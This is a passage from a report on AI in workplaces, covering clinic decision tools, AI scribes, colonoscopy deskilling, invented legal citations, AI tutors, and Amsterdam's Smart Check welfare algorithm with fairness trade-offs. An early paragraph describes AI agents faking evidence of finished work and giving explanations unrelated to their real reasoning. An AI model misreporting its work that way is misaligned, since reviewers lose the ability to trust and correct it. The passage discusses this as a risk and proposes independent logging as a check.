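Cranefield and Oren also discuss a proposal by other researchers that would suit the social workers as well as the software. An agent would be accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and before accepting a goal it could state what resources it needs. If the organisation didn't provide them, there would be a record of that. A social worker would be much better protected than she is now if she could accept the duty to check drafts on condition that she has ten minutes for each.

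They expect accountability to motivate agents, since a rational agent would put more effort into goals for which it might face a sanction. This may hold for software designed to weigh costs and benefits, but it is uncertain whether it holds for a language model. The department should therefore treat suspended access as protection for families, not as a punishment the agent will learn from.

A reviewer must also decide whether to believe the agent's account. Cranefield and Oren note that "account" can mean a financial record kept to a standard or a story that justifies what someone did. Language models are very good at producing the second kind. An agent that can fake a picture of its finished work could also give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its decision. The records software should therefore log each action independently, so that a reviewer can compare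 the explanation with what happened.

With that safeguard, the mother could question the agent directly. At nine in the evening, well before any official reviewed the case, it could play her the recorded passage and show her that the summary had left out "some evenings". A person would still have to decide whether the sentence in the summary was fair to her.

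## What happened when professions took up AI

The municipality and its note-taking tool are invented, so they illustrate Dignum's account but can't test it. Researchers have now measured some of the results of using AI in hospitals, courts, schools and laboratories. If Dignum is right, the same model should do better or worse depending on who uses it, for what and under which rules. Those conditions matter less than she thinks if a better model brings better results wherever people install it.

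Few studies directly test how much an organisation's managers and rules contribute to the results of using AI. A typical randomised trial gives a tool to half the staff of one organisation and compares them with the other half. That is a good way to find out whether the tool helps there, but both halves work under the same managers and rules, so the trial can't measure their effect.

### Two early hospital cases

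Google built a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In laboratory tests it did about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with staff at 11 clinics in Thailand that used the system. Most clinics had no dark room, so many photographs came out badly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the first 1,800 or so. Patients whose photographs were rejected were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because a referral could mean a long and perhaps needless journey.

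A better model might have accepted darker photographs, although darkening the room with a thick curtain might have worked just as well. A better model would not have shortened the distance patients had to travel to the hospital. Beede and colleagues had no comparison group, so they couldn't establish how many patients gained or lost from the system overall.

The second case is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Specialist nurses watched the risk scores on a tablet and phoned emergency doctors about patients the nurses had often never seen. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes the skill this took. Nurses don't usually tell doctors whom to worry about, and these nurses couldn't explain a score because it came without reasons. They learned to read the patient's chart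 first, call at a quiet moment and choose their words carefully.

Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning mending the working relationships that a new tool disrupts. They did not measure whether patients did better, or compare Duke with a hospital that had the model but no nurses doing this work, so their study describes what the nurses did but cannot show how much it affected patients' survival.

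### One model, before and after coaching

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, comes closest to a direct test. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat almost everything. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks what the clinical officer types and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red alert, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

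Penda learned a lot about its own clinics while designing the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians had to click a button to get advice from the first version, and did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then tried giving advice when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. The final version runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record.

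Penda had also greatly improved adherence to guidelines without AI. In 2019 and 2020 it built simple reminders for common conditions into its records software. Together with other efforts to improve quality, these raised adherence from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. The reminders covered few conditions, so Penda wanted something more flexible.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 of those visits.

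In the first month, clinicians had training but no follow-up, and they largely ignored the tool. They left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same rate as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but never displayed. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

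| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

The model was the same in both periods, so it can't explain the improvement. This is the best evidence for Dignum's view in any of the studies here, but it has several weaknesses. During the first month, Penda also made the tool much faster and changed the threshold for alerts, so coaching can't be credited with all of the improvement. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, and the result for tests moved slightly in the opposite direction. The doctors also judged notes rather than patients, and when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the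 analysis.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a stricter trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. This time nobody introduced extra incentives to use it. Treatment failed within 14 days, the main outcome, for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others.

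Those raw figures slightly favour working without the tool, but the adjusted estimate slightly favours the tool. Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The raw percentages therefore partly reflect differences between clinics. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

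Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. A panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

The two studies can't establish that patients would have done better if Penda had coached the clinicians again, because they measured different things. The first study, which included coaching, also found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later. The failure rate was 2 per cent, so the tool had few failures to prevent. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from earlier versions of the tool, which would make the groups more alike.

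Among the 1,000 red alerts, the panel rated only 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, so most of the possible improvement there depended on what clinicians did with good advice. But in the first study, doctors found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool had ended with a green tick for treatment. A newer model would probably catch more of those errors.

Averages can also hide large benefits to a few people. A Nairobi clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her find a heart problem in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Without a specialist within reach, the alert would have helped the child much less.

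### What AI note-taking saves

Doctors have used AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, for longer than most social workers have. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a two-month trial with 238 doctors in 14 specialties. A third got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third got a competitor called Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the third group. DAX reduced it by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

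Although all the doctors worked in comparable conditions, the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is better than DAX, because the plausible ranges for the two products overlap too much. Nabla's range runs from a saving of 17.2 per cent to one of 1.8 per cent, and DAX's from a saving of 9.4 per cent to an increase of 5.9 per cent. Doctors used either product in only about a third of visits, which must have limited the savings. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

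*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a Wisconsin trial that randomly assigned 66 doctors and other practitioners to start using an AI scribe in one of three waves. They used it for a median of 71 per cent of notes. After excluding a few extreme values, the researchers found that it saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 per cent. Professional fulfilment did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360, a medical news site.

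Several differences between the trials could explain why clinicians in Wisconsin used their scribe so much more. The Wisconsin trial accepted only people who were willing to use the scribe, had completed the training, owned an Apple device and saw at least 20 patients a week. They used a third product, Abridge, and nearly all their patients preferred to speak English. Something neither team recorded could also explain the gap. Both trials used random assignment, but neither assigned clinicians to a site at random, so a comparison between the two sites is no better than an observational study with two data points.

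Afshar and Baumann also had to allow for the supplier updating the scribe without notice during the trial, which meant it might work differently in week 15 than in week 2. The team therefore checked documentation figures over rolling two-week periods and investigated any sudden shift. A municipality with sixty social workers could copy this method fairly cheaply.

After the trial, the Wisconsin health system extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians. The number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. Managers had to decide how to use the savings. The health system planned to cut $2 million from its budget, though the money could have paid for longer appointments instead.

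A larger comparison covers more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports that they also saw about half a patient more per week. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, reports that clinicians in what appears to be the same study spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the records software per eight hours of scheduled patient time. The researchers doubt that such a small saving fully explains why clinicians with scribes report less burnout. In Wisconsin, ten clinicians who used the scribe for most visits said they could concentrate better on the patient and felt less mental strain. These changes could plausibly help explain the lower burnout, though ten regular users are likely to be enthusiasts. A department that measured only time saved would miss this explanation.

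### Social workers have less to go on

Research on AI transcription in social work consists mainly of interviews, such as those by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Interviews are a good way to find out where a tool disrupts people's work, but they can't establish how much time it saves or how many records it distorts, because nobody compared similar teams with and without it.

Some organisations also fail to learn from tools they have already tried. Yoo and colleagues cite a US government audit which found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had retired an AI tool for suicide prevention without documenting any lessons. They also cite a review of US child welfare algorithms, which found that developers concentrated on modelling risk and largely left out caseworkers' knowledge and written case histories. A tool built without that knowledge is unlikely to fit caseworkers' work.

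Rickman's test of care-record summaries is a rare case in which the choice of model explains the result. A council could avoid the gender bias in Gemma's summaries by switching to Llama 3, without retraining its social workers.

The medical trials are the best available guide to time savings, and they suggest that the invented municipality was far too optimistic in expecting to save 20 minutes a note. If a note takes 40 minutes and the tool saves 9.5 per cent of that time, as Nabla did, it saves about four minutes. A social worker who writes ten notes a week gains 40 minutes. If her manager has already given her two extra 90-minute visits a week, she ends up 140 minutes worse off each week and has less time than before to check what the tool wrote.

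Home visits differ from medical consultations, so the real saving could be larger or smaller. The department should measure it before the council puts it in the budget.

### Does AI make professionals worse?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors who get used to these markers might look less carefully without them.

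Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI assistance. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of 60 patients per 1,000.

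Lost skill is one explanation, but the doctors' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that busier doctors hurried.

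The colonoscopies with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. That difference could be chance. But if the only change had been that doctors got worse without AI, detection with AI should have risen, since the same device increased detection by about a fifth in a separate trial. Something else, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, may have reduced detection in all the examinations. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

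*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports a different result from Japan, where one centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. This study also has limits, because it covered only one centre and excluded examinations by novices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

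Clinicians at Penda may have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the others. One possible reason is that Penda clinicians make their own decisions before the tool comments, whereas the colonoscopy system points at the spot while the doctor is still looking. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two settings. Employers could test it by having some staff write their own summary before they see the AI's draft.

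Even if some skill is lost, patients may gain overall. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, note that studies in everyday practice had generally not found the benefit seen in earlier trials. In their study, randomly selected hospitals for US veterans received the devices. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at the equipped sites and fell slightly elsewhere, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

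This result counts in favour of the technology. The devices were randomly assigned to hospitals, so good management or keen doctors are unlikely to explain the average gain. Surroundings may still matter, since the average may combine hospitals that gained a lot with others that gained nothing. But a buyer in a similar hospital can reasonably expect some benefit without first reorganising the whole department.

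### Invented cases in court

Lawyers' mistakes with AI are unusually visible because judges and opponents look up the cases cited. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many involve people who had no lawyer. The total has kept growing, but it doesn't measure how often AI misleads lawyers, since nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

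Courts soon began to look beyond the person who used the AI. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred him to his regulator. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and the leaders of the profession had to take practical measures.

A month later, a federal judge in Alabama decided in *Johnson v. Dunn* that fines were not deterring lawyers. One lawyer had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's drafts, and none of the three lawyers responsible for the filings had checked them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish their firm, which already had rules on the use of AI. Those rules were an institution, but they had not led anyone to check the citations.

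Better technology could solve much of this problem. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which retrieves material from a legal database, or with no AI. Both tools made the students considerably more productive. Compared with students who had no AI, those using o1-preview produced more invented material, and those using Vincent AI produced about the same amount. The tasks and the kind of people were the same, so the difference came from the tool.

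A tool that cites only real cases may still cite one that doesn't support the argument. This error is subtler than an invented case because a judge who looks up the case will find that it exists, so somebody still has to read the case to catch the error.

### Three AI tutors, three results

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 seem to contradict one another. In Sierra Leone, teachers led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026) that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and other pupils.

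In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from the platform without it.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

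Three trials that differ in at least half a dozen ways are too few to show which difference mattered. The explanation may well be that a tutor works when a teacher leads its use and fails when students are left alone with it. The Tennessee result supports part of this, because students can't learn from a tutor they don't open, however good it is. But the trials also differ in the students' ages, the countries, the tutors and the measure of success. A pupil in Sierra Leone may have had no other source of extra help, whereas a student in Tennessee could have asked a parent or watched a video. University grades also reflect things other than learning, such as how an instructor marks.

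To find out, researchers would have to vary the model and the surroundings separately. Suppose they randomly divide 80 similar schools into four groups of 20. Two groups get last year's tutor and two get this year's. For each tutor, teachers lead the sessions in one group, and pupils use it when they like in the other. The table shows two invented outcomes, in standard deviations gained.

| | Outcome A: older tutor | Outcome A: newer tutor | Outcome B: older tutor | Outcome B: newer tutor |
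|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher leads | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Pupils decide | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

In outcome A, the teacher adds 0.17 with either tutor and the newer tutor adds only 0.05, so a school would do better to spend its money on preparing teachers than on upgrading the tutor. In outcome B, the newer tutor is nearly as good without the teacher as with her. The surroundings mattered for the old technology but hardly matter for the new one, at least for test scores.

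Outcome B should worry supporters of Dignum's account, and the three trials don't rule it out. A much better tutor might hold pupils' attention by itself. It might also do more of their homework, and lower grades like those at the American university could then become more common. To find out, schools have to repeat the comparison when the technology changes, because a trial of last year's tutor is weak evidence about this year's.

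### Scientists save time and fall behind

Science seems to be among the professions that benefit most. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half used it every day. However, about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

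Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten promising hypotheses a month and has the staff and equipment to test eight. Its backlog grows by two a month. With AI, it comes up with 20 and tests ten, so it completes a quarter more tests, but its backlog grows by ten a month. A model that is better only at proposing hypotheses would lengthen the queue further, whereas one that could run experiments or pick out the hypotheses worth testing might shorten it.

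The survey has limits. People are poor judges of how much time they save, two of the three organisations behind it belong to a company that sells AI, and scientists who like AI may have been more likely to answer. A growing backlog may be useful, since a laboratory can pick better ideas from 50 than from five. But someone has to choose among them, and if the head of the laboratory spends the seven hours she saved reading hypotheses that nobody will test, she has gained no time.

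## A worked case: Amsterdam's welfare screening algorithm

Studies of AI in the workplace usually start after a tool is in place and seldom examine the decision to build it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of systems deployed by public bodies are rare. Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, is an exception. The city gave journalists the code, documents and aggregate test results, so outsiders can follow the project from its purpose to its cancellation.

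### Why the city wanted an algorithm

Amsterdam knew how badly such projects could go. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered parents to repay childcare benefits, using an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that over 20,000 families were falsely accused. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, counts nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal pushed families into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over it in 2021. In 2020, a court had ruled that SyRI, another national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud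 Scorecard" that counted gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases, without bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay it. One city document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

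### Who had a say

Smart Check would take over the caseworkers' first screening and send its flags to investigators, whose past decisions would also be used to train it. The city's data scientists built the model, and several reviewers approved it, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought it had unfixable problems. The elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, years after work had started. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

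The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, spoke for welfare applicants. City staff presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021 and met with it twice more. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, lists three objections. The Council thought treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory. It also thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and doing so without transparency or democratic control. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop, pointing out that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

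The city removed age and several other variables but carried on with the project. Removing a variable addresses the complaint about that variable, but not the complaint that scoring every applicant to find 3 per cent of them is disproportionate, which would apply to any list of variables. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check, and he may have been right. But if the city was going to build the model regardless of the Council's views, the Council could influence only how it was built.

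Openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial and notes that city politicians later shared the Participation Council's concerns. However, the city stopped the project 20 months after the Council's advice, and the official in charge cited the pilot's results. The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Its successor is still an advisory council and has at most twelve seats, with at least six for clients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

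### What the model predicted

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, which used 15 features of an application, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which roughly adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised a score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

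Employees reviewed a flagged application before it could be refused. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee first checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. People were in this dataset because somebody had suspected them, so the model learned little about ordinary applicants. In addition, more than half the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the city's benefit recipients.

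The label was also a problem. City staff judged which applications were "investigation-worthy", a much broader category than fraud, and the city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to see a missing document as suspicious when the applicant was foreign, the model would have learned the same bias. Every fairness figure for Smart Check has this weakness, because it relies on officials' opinions as the correct answers.

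### Measuring fairness

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), published the same month, explains that models often become biased by using sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check was biased by nationality even though it had no access to it, presumably because other features were correlated with nationality.

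The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. Unlike the algorithm, the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a model is biased, and against whom, depends on the measure of bias used. Lighthouse Reports gives four figures for the original model, comparing applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the others.

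| Question | Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many applicants does the model flag? | Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| How many applicants does it flag wrongly? | False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Of those who need no investigation, how many does it flag? | False positive rate (FPR) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Of those it flags, how many need no investigation? | False discovery rate (FDR) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
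| How many applicants do need investigation? | Base rate (*p*) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Of those who need it, how many does the model miss? | False negative rate (FNR) | 40.8% | 55.6% |

The base rate is the share of applicants in each group who needed investigation, and it can be calculated from the model's errors. The model wrongly flagged 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants, and these people were 43.88 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation. Those who needed no investigation were therefore 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40.3 per cent, of all non-Dutch applicants, and the other 59.7 per cent did need it. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 ÷ 25.86 gives 53.0 per cent who needed no investigation and 47.0 per cent who did.

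The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. Among applicants whose paperwork was in order, a non-Dutch applicant had a 44 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth measure, because their flags were more likely to be mistakes.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on efficiency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most when a test only triggers a second look, whereas false positives matter most when the result is detention. Smart Check falls between the two because the second look could include a home visit, which gave the city good reason to care about false positives.

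However, the model could have met the city's standard perfectly and still put non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate at higher risk of being flagged than their Dutch counterparts. Suppose it wrongly flagged exactly 15 per cent of all applicants in each group. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants have nothing to investigate, so the mistakes would fall on a smaller part of that group. The false positive rate would be 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 per cent for Dutch applicants.

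### What the theorem rules out

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that connects these measures. Written with the false discovery rate, it is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For non-Dutch applicants this gives 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44, and for Dutch applicants 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26, which match the table. If the city made flags equally reliable for both groups and missed the same share of problem cases in each, the second and third factors would be the same for both groups. The first would still be 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch applicants, so the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have to be about two-thirds higher. No choice of features or threshold can change that while the base rates stay the same.

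Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. The equation shows that some imbalance of this kind was unavoidable, because 51 per cent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants.

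The exact theorem is that if two groups have different base rates, a yes-or-no classifier cannot have the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and false negative rate in both, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone rightly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for risk scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, three conditions cannot all hold: a given score corresponds to the same probability of having the predicted property in both groups, people who have the property have the same average score in both, and people who don't have it also have the same average score in both. The three researchers point out that this applies to human decision-makers too, so Amsterdam's caseworkers could not have avoided the problem either.

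The theorem rules out perfect equality on all three rates at once, which still leaves a city two options. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem supports when it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another".

One way out is to equalise two of the rates and let the third differ. Amsterdam could have given non-Dutch applicants the same false positive rate and false discovery rate as Dutch applicants. According to the equation, the model would then have found only 27 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation, while wrongly flagging 26 per cent of those that didn't. That is hardly better than drawing names at random, so this option would be useless in practice.

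The other is a more accurate model, which can shrink all the gaps at once. Suppose that, with the same base rates, a better model wrongly flagged 100 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 105 of every 1,000 Dutch ones, and correctly flagged 350 and 300 respectively. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 5, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6 to 4. The gaps in the other measures would also shrink. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to equality on supposedly incompatible measures. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all their conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable, which is for the city to decide.

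The base rates can also change, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the classic results treat them as fixed. In Amsterdam, some of the difference in base rates may have come from forms that were hard to follow in a second language, or from investigators who judged foreign applicants more strictly. Clearer forms and stricter definitions might have brought the rates closer together and eased the conflict between the measures without any change to the algorithm.

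### Reweighting the data

The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if the bias remained, so it reweighted the training data. It gave investigation-worthy cases less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if the person had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that were not investigation-worthy.

In an invented example, the team has 1,000 past investigations from each group, and 600 of the non-Western cases and 470 of the Western ones are labelled "investigation-worthy". The team counts each of those 600 as about 0.9 of a case and each of the 470 as about 1.1, which gives both groups a weighted total of roughly 535. It also adjusts the weights of the remaining cases so that each group still adds up to 1,000. The model then learns from data in which the label is equally common in both nationality groups.

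After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, as the city had wanted. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved a closer look. De Koning took the result as permission to continue, "because it was fair".

The model had become less fair by other measures. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as one would expect if the model flags more Dutch applicants while their base rate stays lower. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged wrongly, and that gap widened too. The city hadn't noticed because it hadn't included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

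De Zwart had warned the city about this sort of effect. In a letter to officials, he argued that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) has since proved a related result about measures rather than subgroups. If the data for two groups differ at all, a model can pass every test on any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another. The paper also shows that larger, well-chosen lists leave less room for hidden unfairness, so testing is still worthwhile. A city that has tested eight groupings on one measure can report those results, but can't conclude from them that its model is fair.

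### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months), Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, a flag could have consequences for the applicant.

Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but they mostly increased and were hardly more likely to find a problem than before.

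Investigations probably rose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. Lighthouse Reports suggests this explanation, since the model was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating. A model that finds half of all problem cases and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the rest would flag 400 of 1,000 applications if 500 were problem cases, and 250 of those flags would be correct. If only 70 were problem cases, it would still flag 314 applications, but only 35 correctly. The city could have raised the threshold fairly easily.

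Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern the city had found among its caseworkers. So the staff who judged the flags may have influenced the result, but no one has tested this.

Chance might also have contributed. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 160 of the 800 women and 131 of the 800 men. Women would then be 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, as in the pilot. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear in about 6 per cent of such pilots. These counts are invented, and the real ones may be more conclusive, but a pilot of this size could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

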